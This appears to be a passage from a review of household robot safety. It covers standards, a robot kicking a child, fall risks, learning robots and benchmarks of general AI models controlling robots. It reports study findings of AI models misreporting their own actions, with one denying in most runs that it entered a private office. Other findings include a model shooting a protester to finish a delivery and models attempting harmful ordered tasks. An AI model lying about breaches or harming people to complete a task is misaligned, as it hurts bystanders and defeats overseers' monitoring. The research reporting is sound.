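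ISO 13482, which is closer to household use, covers personal care robots but excludes toys, medical devices and anything faster than 20 km/h (ISO, 2014). It deals mainly with hazards to people and includes pets and property "where appropriate". A revision is under way, but IEEE Spectrum's *Home Robot Safety Is All About Relationships* (2026) reports that the proposed text covers how to identify hazards and assess risks but sets no limits or test methods for the complexities of people and robots working together. Jae-Seong Lee, a technology policy researcher in South Korea, considers this a serious gap. A lack of research on collisions does not explain the delay. Sárosi (2025), in *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life*, reviewed 121 studies, most of which concentrated on physical safety, and found that standards lag behind the technology.

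### Children hurt at public shows

In early June 2026, news spread that a humanoid robot had kicked a kindergarten-age boy at an amusement park in Xinjiang, China. The boy leaned in during a martial arts show, and the robot's spinning kick hit him in the abdomen. In *The Moment a Child Approached, a Kick to the Stomach*, Lim (2026) identifies the robot as a G1 from the Chinese company Unitree and reports that the child wasn't seriously hurt.

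Lim puts the robot's kicking force at about 100 newtons and cites experts who warn that this can cause a young child severe pain and sometimes damage internal organs. The industrial specification permits 110 newtons against an adult's abdomen, and more than twice Lim's figure in a brief impact. Lim's figure is for the model in general, and it may be too low for this particular kick, which nobody measured. If it is roughly right, the kick that made a child double up in pain was within the limits set for factory workers.

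Learning played no apparent part in the kick. Lim describes such shows as programmed routines, and *Humanoid Robot Kicks Small Child in the Stomach During Public Demonstration* (Prada, 2026) reports that engineers said the robot was working "as intended". The robot carried out its routine without allowing for a child who came too close. Lim also mentions a G1 that injured a child in March when it swung its arm during a dance at a festival, and a robot at a sports event that left its track and ran into a spectator.

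These accidents show that a household robot needs safeguards for when people nearby move suddenly, even if its policy never changes. Exploration would add to the risk by making the robot's own movements harder to predict too. All of the accidents happened in front of crowds, so they don't show how often robots hurt people at home.

### What contact limits miss

A household robot can stay within every limit on force, pressure, speed and distance and still endanger a child. For example, it might find a button battery on the floor and hand it to a two-year-old, moving its arm at 0.1 m/s, stopping at a safe distance and letting go as soon as the child takes hold. If the child swallows the battery, it can burn through the esophagus within hours.

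Whether it is safe for a robot to hand someone an object depends on the object, the person and what the person is likely to do next. Handing a battery to an adult would be helpful, but a small child might swallow it. A robot could also carry bleach to the kitchen in a drinking glass, or put a pan of oil on the heat and leave to answer the door. A filter that checks each movement cannot correct the last case, because the harm comes from what the robot fails to do.

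Households contain thousands of objects, many of them dangerous only in combination, so researchers have begun to test general-purpose AI models on household hazards. The numerical limits remain useful because a robot that understands these hazards can still hit someone, a risk that homes share with factories.

### When cutting the power makes a robot fall

An emergency stop normally cuts the power. A robot arm bolted to a bench has brakes that then hold it in place, and a robot on a wide wheeled base stays upright. A humanoid standing on two legs has to keep adjusting its balance, so cutting its power creates a risk that it will fall.

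A simplified calculation shows how quickly this happens. Treat a humanoid as a rigid pole 1.3 metres tall that pivots at its feet. If it loses power while leaning by 5 degrees, it hits the floor after

t ≈ 1.1 seconds,

and its top end lands at

v = √(3gL) = √(3 × 9.8 × 1.3) ≈ 6.2 m/s,

where g is the acceleration due to gravity and L is the height. That is about six times the speed worked out above for a 5 kg part and an adult's abdomen. A real robot may crumple at the knees and land more gently, but a toddler beside it would still have about a second to get out of the way.

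The robot could crouch or sit before the power goes off. This requires the motors and balance software to keep working for a second or two, so the robot can't do it if the balance software has failed. If a hand is trapped in the gripper, the robot should release the hand immediately while keeping its legs working, which a single button that cuts all power can't do. The robot also needs a rule for what it is carrying, because sitting down with a pan of boiling water brings the water closer to any child nearby.

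The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, leaves room for such designs. An emergency stop must end the hazard quickly "without creating additional risks", and may trigger protective movements where necessary. A machine doesn't need an emergency stop if one wouldn't make it safer. Other requirements are harder for a humanoid to meet. A power failure must not create a hazard, and nothing the machine is holding may fall. A two-legged robot whose battery runs out could fall over and drop what it is carrying, which would breach both requirements.

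ISO is drafting the first international standard for robots that balance actively. The draft, ISO/CD 25785-1, covers robots that could become unstable without power, but only in workplaces that exclude or restrict the public. It refers makers of household robots to standards such as ISO 13482. Work on the draft began in July 2025 and follows a three-year timetable, according to Novanta's *How Global Safety Standards for Humanoid Robotics Are Being Built*, so the finished standard is unlikely before mid-2028. *International Robotic Safety Conference 2025* notes that until such standards exist, users of two-legged robots bear the risk of injury and damage from falls. Prather's *The Future of Humanoid Standards* adds that existing standards also overlook untrained people who interact with the robot. Robot Today's *Standards and Regulations* describes China as the only jurisdiction with a complete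 national standard for humanoids.

Many safe exploration methods need a fallback policy that leads to a safe resting state. A robot arm on a bench can reach such a state from almost any position, but a humanoid carrying a laundry basket on the stairs may have none within reach, so it has to plan how to get to one before it tries anything new. Makers can avoid much of this problem by putting household robots on wheels, but those robots then can't use stairs.

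### Robots that practised in kitchens and homes

Early experiments used toy versions of a home. In *ALAN*, Mendonca, Bahl and Pathak (2023) let a robot arm explore two play kitchens without giving it a goal. The robot received a reward for changing its surroundings, which the system measured from camera images after removing the robot from them. It also favoured actions whose effect on the scene was hard to predict. It thus learned to move things such as cupboard doors, and could then reproduce a scene shown in a photograph.

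Learning by seeking out large, unpredictable changes is efficient in a play kitchen but dangerous in a real one, because smashing a jar changes the scene more than opening a cupboard does, and less predictably. The experiment was safe mostly because the setting contained nothing valuable or alive.

In the 2024 paper *Adaptive Mobile Manipulation for Articulated Objects in the Open World*, Xiong, Mendonca and colleagues had a wheeled robot practise on 20 doors, drawers, cupboards and fridges in four university buildings. The robot began by imitating demonstrations and succeeded 50% of the time, which rose to 95% after less than an hour of practice on each object. The robot monitored the electric current in its joints and abandoned an attempt if the current rose too high, which limited how hard it could pull on a locked door. This safeguard mainly protected the robot, and protecting a person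 caught behind the door would have required a lower limit.

In *Continuously Improving Mobile Manipulation with Autonomous Real-World RL*, Mendonca, Panov and colleagues had four-legged Spot robots practise four tasks, including moving chairs and standing up a dustpan. They gave the robots basic knowledge of each task and chose goals so that one attempt set up the next with little human help. Average success reached 80%, three to four times that of earlier methods. These tasks tolerate mistakes because a robot can start again from wherever it leaves a chair, whereas it couldn't retry a task with an egg it had broken.

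Physical Intelligence's *A VLA That Learns From Experience* (2025) applied learning from practice to a large vision-language-action model. The method, called RECAP, repeats four steps:

1. The robot attempts the task, and a human operator takes over when it makes a mistake.
2. Someone marks each attempt as a success or a failure.
3. A neural network learns to estimate how many steps remain until success, with a large penalty for failure.
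4. The model learns from all the data, with each action labelled as better or worse than expected, and the robot then asks it for the better kind.

The label depends on the *advantage*, which for a successful attempt is roughly

A = steps expected before − steps taken − steps expected after.

Suppose a robot folding a shirt predicts that it needs 200 more steps, and 50 steps later predicts that it needs 120 more instead of 150. A is then 30, and the actions in those 50 steps count as better than expected. On some of the hardest tasks, RECAP more than doubled the number of tasks completed per hour and roughly halved the failure rate. One trained robot folded unfamiliar laundry in a new home for more than two hours without interruption, and another made espresso for 13 hours.

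Folding clothes for two hours in a real home is a notable result for a learned policy, although the task involves no heat, blades or heavy objects. The reward doesn't account for harm, so if the robot saves 30 steps by sweeping a glass off the table, those actions are still labeled good unless someone marks the attempt as a failure. The main protection was the operator's corrections, which require a trained person whom an ordinary household doesn't have.

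Later systems take on longer chores. *MobiAgent* (2026) describes a robot that improves its policies over successive rounds, and tests it on a household task: opening a door, collecting bottles, throwing them away and cleaning a table. For a simpler job, the system divides the work into four steps: go to the bottle, pick it up, go to the bin and put it in. If each step succeeded 95% of the time, the whole job would succeed about 81% of the time. The robot could also complete all four steps and still cause harm, for example by throwing away someone's medicine.

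Others avoid practice in the home altogether. *SimVLA* (2026) trains a policy in simulated kitchens and then tries it without further training in a mock kitchen, a pantry and a real home. The robot has two arms on a three-wheeled base. Its real-world tests comprise 2,120 attempts, but they become thinner as the setting becomes more realistic:

| Setting | Tasks | Attempts per task for each policy |
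|---|---|---|
| Mock kitchen | 5 | 20 |
| Pantry | 3 | 20 |
| Real home | 2 | 10 |

A policy tested on every task would make 100 attempts in the mock kitchen and 20 in the home. That is enough to compare policies, but a policy that had no accidents in 20 attempts could still have an accident rate of about 14%.

### How robots in customers' homes learn

Robots sold for homes appear to learn mainly through central training. The company 1X opened orders for its NEO humanoid in October 2025 at $20,000. If the robot doesn't know a chore, the owner can book a 1X employee to guide it through the task remotely. 1X uses these sessions to train a new model and later delivers the improved policy as an update.

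The maker can test each version of a household robot's policy before customers receive it, as Waymo can with its cars. Between updates, the robot can still record where the mugs go without changing its policy.

Household robots that learn from camera images can harm privacy irreversibly, because no later update can retrieve pictures that have leaked. In December 2022, Eileen Guo reported in *MIT Technology Review* that pictures taken by robot vacuum cleaners, including one of a woman on a toilet, had ended up in private groups on social media. The manufacturer, iRobot, had sent them to a contractor whose workers labelled images for training. iRobot said that the pictures came from special development models, whose users had agreed to share data. Learning on the robot itself would keep more images inside the home, but it would make it harder for the maker to check what the robot had learned.

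### European rules on machines that keep learning

The Machinery Regulation applies from 20 January 2027 and deals directly with what it calls "self-evolving behaviour". Mahler (2024), in *Smart Robotics in the EU Legal Framework*, treats this as one of its main innovations. The regulation allows a machine to learn, subject to several conditions:

- The manufacturer sets the limits of the safety functions in its risk assessment, and neither the machine nor its user may change settings or rules in a way that could create a hazard, including during a learning phase.
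- The machine must stay within its "defined task and movement space".
- It must be possible to correct the machine at any time.
- Where software performs a safety function, the machine must record its safety-related decisions, and the data must remain available for a year.

The manufacturer's risk assessment must also cover hazards that could arise as the machine's behaviour changes in intended ways. These rules suit a robot with a fixed safety filter that constrains a learning policy, but they barely allow for a robot that has to discover its own limits. The second condition is also hard to apply to a general-purpose robot. "Stack the dishwasher in this kitchen" defines a task and a space, but it is less clear that "help around the house" does.

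European Union law requires a third-party assessment for learning systems that ensure safety functions. Legislators singled out these systems because their opacity and dependence on data could make harm more likely and more severe. A person detector that kept learning would need the assessment, but a policy that learns to stack plates wouldn't if a separate, fixed system kept people safe. The regulation doesn't define "self-evolving", however, so it is unclear whether the term covers a network that the maker trained with machine learning and then froze. The European Commission plans to publish a guide in the last quarter of 2026. IBF Solutions reports that draft chapters dated 18 October are available and that their content may still change.

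It is also unclear whether the regulation covers household robots. It excludes appliances for domestic use that fall under the EU's laws on low-voltage or radio equipment, and gives washing machines with Wi-Fi as an example. A humanoid with Wi-Fi that washes dishes might count as an appliance, or as machinery because of its arms and range of movement.

Other laws would apply either way. Osborne Clarke's *The regulation of consumer robotics* (2026) lists the General Product Safety Regulation, in force since December 2024, and a revised Product Liability Directive that applies from December 2026. Under the directive, a court deciding whether a product was defective must consider the effect of the product's ability to keep learning after sale. A maker therefore can't avoid liability simply by blaming an accident on what the robot learned in the customer's home.

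The EU's AI Act has two provisions on high-risk systems that continue to learn. One requires developers to reduce the risk that a system's biased outputs feed back into its later training. Under the other, changes that the provider planned and documented at the first assessment don't count as substantial, so they don't require the new assessment that a substantial change normally would. This is similar to the American plans for changes to medical devices.

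The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amendment in force since July, changed how these provisions apply to robots. It removed machinery from the list of products to which the AI Act's high-risk requirements apply directly. The Commission must instead write matching requirements into the Machinery Regulation, and these must apply by 2 August 2028. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* confirms that the Machinery Regulation still takes effect in January 2027, so its own rules on learning will apply before the matching requirements do.

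The amendment lists the parts of the AI Act that the Commission has to carry over. They include the provision on feedback but not the one on planned changes. The Machinery Regulation has its own rule on planned changes, under which a modification is substantial only if the manufacturer didn't foresee or plan it, it makes the machine more dangerous, and it requires significant new protection. Whoever makes such a modification has to have the machine assessed again. That works when an engineer installs an update, but it is much less clear who would be responsible if a household robot changed its own policy.

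## Whether a general-purpose AI model can supply the constraints

Nobody could list every hazard in a home in advance, but a general-purpose AI model might make the list unnecessary. Models such as Claude, GPT and Gemini are trained on much of what people have written and filmed, including material about arteries and motorway closures, so engineers don't have to specify that toddlers shouldn't have knives. If one model could apply all this knowledge reliably, it could constrain a surgical robot, a car and a kitchen arm, and engineers would have far less prior knowledge to assemble for each setting.

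The argument gets stronger as models improve. In *Project Fetch*, Ilie, Freeman and Troy (2026) report that in August 2025 Claude Opus 4.1 couldn't operate a robot dog by itself because it got stuck trying to connect to it. By June 2026 Claude Opus 4.7, working alone, was about 20 times faster than the fastest human team at the tasks people had completed in the earlier experiment. They add that language models are still far from solving robotics.

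A model can supply a constraint only if it has the relevant rule, detects when the rule applies, and acts on it in time. If a robot is carrying a bread knife when a child walks in, the model has to classify the knife as dangerous to a child, identify the shape behind the table as a child, and stop the arm before the knife reaches the child.

### Rules in plain language

In *AutoRT* (2024), an early system of this kind, a general model chose what a group of robots should practise. It used camera images of a room to propose tasks that suited the objects there, then checked them against a written list of rules called a *robot constitution*. This is closer to safe exploration than most later work, because the rules limited which new things the robots tried. But the robots also had force limits and people watching them, so their record can't show what the rules would have achieved alone.

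Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues (2025) argue in *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* that a constitution written by hand can't cover the many rare dangers, so they had models write the rules. They gave a model an image of an ordinary home or office scene, and it proposed a dangerous change, such as adding a small child beside the robot. An image generator made the change, and the model then wrote good and bad instructions for the new scene, along with rules against the bad ones. They drew further scenarios from hospital injury reports.

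The result was the first ASIMOV benchmark, which tests whether a model can tell that an instruction is undesirable in a particular context. For example, a demolition robot may pick up a chainsaw to cut off a table leg, but a robot butler clearing the dinner table shouldn't. With the best generated constitution, the model agreed with people 84.3% of the time, more often than when it had human-written rules or no rules. Automatic amendments raised another constitution's score from 68.7% to 80.6%.

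So a general model can write better rules than people, at least by this measure. Some of the remaining disagreements may be matters of taste, since the labels cover preferences as well as safety. Sermanet and colleagues offer a general method for writing rules, but they decline to recommend one constitution for all robots because rules "require customization to different legal, cultural and administrative contexts".

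### From a written scene to a camera image

*Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues, 2025) introduces a harder benchmark, ASIMOV-2.0, built from American emergency-room reports and industrial safety standards. In one scenario, a three-year-old boy has a pill in his mouth from a grandmother's pill case. The table gives results for leading models of September 2025.

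| What the model had to do | Material | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Choose the likeliest injury from four options | Written scenarios | 92.3% correct, averaged over three leading models |
| Judge how an action would change the danger | Written scenarios | 74% correct at best |
| Find the last moment when a robot could prevent the injury | Short generated videos | Within half a second in 56% of videos for Gemini 2.5 Pro |
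| Point only to objects within the robot's stated limits | Generated images | Broke the limits in 38.6% of cases at best |

The models were strong on knowledge of injuries but weaker at judging actions, which matters more for a robot that has to choose what to do. They were also worse at recognising risks in video than in text, with a gap of 27% for Claude Opus 4.1 and 40% for GPT-5.

The high rate of broken limits is especially significant because the instructions stated the limits, for example that each arm could lift no more than 10 kg. In another case, the instructions said that the robot's simple clamp couldn't hold anything likely to swing round in its grip, but all three leading models failed to see how this applied and chose unsafe places to grasp the object.

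Jindal and colleagues took a Gemini model built for robots and trained it on 200 labelled images to list each object and decide whether it met the limit. After this training, its violation rate fell below that of every other model they tested. This supports the case for general models, because adapting one to a new robot might take a few hundred examples instead of a separate engineering project, although somebody still has to know the robot's limits and write them down.

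Google DeepMind has since moved from questions about pictures to controlling robots. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) introduced a benchmark called ASIMOV-Agentic, which measures whether a model refuses unsafe commands, predicts which tasks are possible and asks a person for help when uncertain. The announcement describes Gemini Robotics ER 2 as better at stopping a robot when someone comes too close. However, Google DeepMind's *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* calls its models' ability to stop for people "not a guaranteed safety-rated system". *ARC* (2026), a proposal for governing robots in use, adds that passing ASIMOV-Agentic doesn't settle what a particular robot may do at a particular site.

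### Good answers and bad actions

The clearest comparison between knowing a rule and following it comes from Anthropic's *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots* (Bhamidipaty, Robson et al., 2026). The study gave five current Claude models six everyday scenarios, first as written hypotheticals and then with the model controlling a simulated robot. The models were nearly always helpful, honest and harmless in text, but they behaved much less safely when controlling the robot, often because they failed to understand their surroundings. Claude Haiku 5.5 brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 simulations.

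Bhamidipaty and colleagues designed the scenarios to bring out failures and caution that the results don't reflect real-world rates, so the 30% figure isn't an estimate of how often a household robot would do this. It does show that a model can pass a written test about knives and toddlers and still fail when it has to identify from camera images what the robot is holding and who is asking for it.

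Claude Fable 5.1 failed differently, denying in 62 of 100 simulations that it had entered a private office when it knew or suspected that it had. If engineers used a model's own reports to track when it broke a limit, they would miss many breaches, and training wouldn't discourage them.

Popular AI (2026), in *AI robot arms were told to stab, burn and poison*, reports on RoboHarm, a benchmark in which GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.1 and the robot model MolmoAct2 were ordered to carry out five hazardous tasks with physical two-armed robots. In 300 trials there were only 22 explicit refusals, 20 of them from one model refusing one task. The 97% attempt rate in Downing (2026), *AI-controlled robot arms attempted harmful tasks 97% of the time*, is hard to reconcile with 22 refusals, unless some robots went ahead after refusing or the figure leaves out some trials. Stabbing a baby doll, one of the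 tasks, hurts nobody, so an attempt doesn't prove that the model would stab a child, but mixing bleach with other chemicals is harder to excuse.

Some models also do harm without being told to. In *We Gave Five AIs a Robot, a Package and a Gun*, Kezin, hronir and Chua (2026) asked models to use a simulated robot armed with a gun to deliver a package. When a protester blocked the warehouse entrance, GPT-5.6 shot the protester in 21 of 30 runs and carried on with the delivery. Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra never shot anyone. This is encouraging about the best models, but a robot's maker can't assume that every general-purpose model will behave safely.

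### Thinking while the world moves

Most of these tests leave out how long a model takes to decide. *RT-SAFE* (Xu, Ren and colleagues, 2026) measured this by having eight general models steer a robot through simulated city streets, mostly along pavements and crossings. The 36 routes included pedestrians, vehicles, oil and puddles. At each step, the model looked at camera images and chose one of 16 moves, turns or waits. An episode counted as safe only if the robot arrived without a collision, contact with a hazard or a traffic violation.

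Xu and colleagues ran the busiest version of each route in two ways. In one, the simulation paused while the model computed its decision, and in the other, the simulation kept running.

| | Paused while the model decides | Keeps moving |
|---|---|---|
| Robot reached its destination | 91.3% | 94.1% |
| Robot arrived without a safety event | 19.8% | 0.7% |
| Collisions per episode | 3.3 | 40.7 |
| Collisions while deciding | 0 | 34.3 |

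The 0.7% is about two safe episodes out of 288. Slow decisions explain most of the extra collisions, though the models also received different instructions about timing in the two versions. The total probably overstates the danger, since people on a real pavement would often walk around a robot that had stopped. But even with the simulation paused, four out of five episodes included a safety event, so faster computers wouldn't solve the whole problem.

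Raising the models' reasoning effort above the default made results worse overall in tests by Xu and colleagues. Collisions during movement fell slightly, from 6.4 to 5.9 per episode, but collisions while the models were deciding what to do rose from 34.3 to 56.1. Claude Fable 5.1 took 5.8 seconds to respond at medium effort and 51.9 seconds at the higher setting.

Engineers could give the slow decisions to a general model and the fast ones to a simpler controller. Gao and colleagues note that slow planning and rapid correction of contact can work together if their outputs stay consistent. Xu and colleagues left out any such controller, so their results are not evidence against this design. A general model might propose the controller's limits on distance, speed and force, but someone would still have to verify those limits for the particular robot.

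### Finished models and learning robots

Apart from AutoRT, these tests mainly measure what a finished model does, not whether a robot stays safe while it learns. *EmbodiedGovBench* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026) makes the same distinction between benchmarks such as Safety Gym, which test whether an agent stays within limits during learning, and its own, which tests systems already in use.

Tests of finished models still matter for exploration if a fixed general model constrains a separate policy as it learns. But these tests may overestimate how well the general model works, because reward can lead the learning policy to actions that no benchmark contains, as it did with the agent in *Road Runner*.

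Other researchers build safety into training. SafeVLA (2025) used reinforcement learning to train a vision-language-action model under limits on expected cost, as in a constrained Markov decision process. *VLSA* (2025) objects that such training makes safety a soft objective and leaves nothing to enforce a boundary when the robot acts. It proposes adding an explicit layer of constraints to an already trained model.

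*ShieldVLA* (2026) still builds safety into training, but it gets the safety costs from a general vision-language model that scores images for danger according to a written rubric, so people don't have to label every step. The robot's policy uses these scores to learn an estimate of its safe region. The policy seeks reward inside the region and concentrates on recovery near the edge. Across five benchmarks, the method cut the total safety cost by 57% on average and raised the task success rate by 0.13 compared with SafeVLA.

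This is a direct attempt to have a general model supply the constraint. It reduces the cost substantially, but 43% remains on average. The method also misses any hazard that the scoring model misses. If that model fails to identify bleach in a bottle, spilling it adds nothing to the cost, so the policy gets no training signal to avoid the spill.

The policy may also have to take a dangerous action before anyone can score it. *SafeDojo* (2026) tries to avoid this by using a video model to predict what the camera would see after an action, then estimating from the predicted images how unsafe the action would be. If the model predicts that an action would cause a spill, the policy can learn from that prediction instead of from a real spill.

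Xu and colleagues also trained a small general model, Qwen3.5-4B. The model first learned from an expert program that could see hidden information, such as how fast each pedestrian was moving. It then ran by itself for 120 simulated episodes, and they trained a new version on both sets of data. Every version had a fixed three-second delay.

| Method | Routes completed | Collisions per 100 metres |
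|---|---|---|
| Instructions only | 25.0% | 17.8 |
| Imitation of the expert | 87.5% | 6.7 |
| Reinforcement learning on expert data | 78.1% | 3.7 |
| The same, with the robot's own attempts added | 87.5% | 2.0 |

The test maps were new to the model, so it had learned something that carried over between cities. But it learned this by practising steering a robot past pedestrians, not from general text, which supports the view that each setting needs its own preparation. Nothing limited the harm in the 120 practice episodes, which was acceptable only because they took place in a simulator. Two collisions every 100 metres would be far too many on a real pavement.

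### Surgery, driving and the home

How much a general model can contribute depends on the setting. The table gives a judgment on each part of the claim.

| Setting | Knows the rule | Sees that it applies | Acts in time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Home | Mostly, except for facts about the household | Not reliably | Often, if the robot can wait |
| Driving | Mostly, except for values that regulators set | Uncertain | Only for hazards visible well ahead |
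| Surgery | In outline, but not for the individual patient | Doubtful, because force is hard to see | Not near a blood vessel |

Of the three settings, the home suits a general-purpose model best. The model's knowledge covers hazards such as batteries, bleach and unattended pans, which limits on contact force can't address. Its training doesn't cover which visitor has a nut allergy, so the owner has to supply that information. The knife simulations suggest that its weak point is recognising danger. Time is often less of a problem, because a robot about to hand someone a small object can hold on to it for six seconds while the model examines it. But if a child runs into the arm, a fast controller has to respond.

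On the road, a general model could help where formulas for following distance can't, such as with cones or a police officer's hand signals. But RT-SAFE tested a robot moving at walking speed on pavements, so its results are little evidence of how well a model would recognise such things from a car. Delay is also much more dangerous at driving speed. Increasing the response time from 0.5 seconds to 5.8 raises the safe following distance in the earlier example from about 40 metres to 250, so a general model that slow can't control the brakes. It might still decide whether to enter a closed lane, because a car travelling at 25 metres per second takes eight seconds to reach cones 200 metres ahead.

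In surgery, a model can learn from textbooks which vessels to avoid, but not how much force a particular patient's scarred liver will bear, and a camera may not show that either. A tool moving at 10 millimetres per second would travel 58 millimetres in 5.8 seconds, and the vessel in the earlier example was only 2 millimetres away. A general model could more plausibly help between movements, for example by checking that the robot has finished one step before it begins another.

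Google DeepMind's model card, *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026), forbids using the model in safety-critical applications, such as those in healthcare and transportation. The ban extends to any area where safety protocols are vital and a malfunction could foreseeably cause injury or property damage, which could include a home kitchen where a toddler is present.
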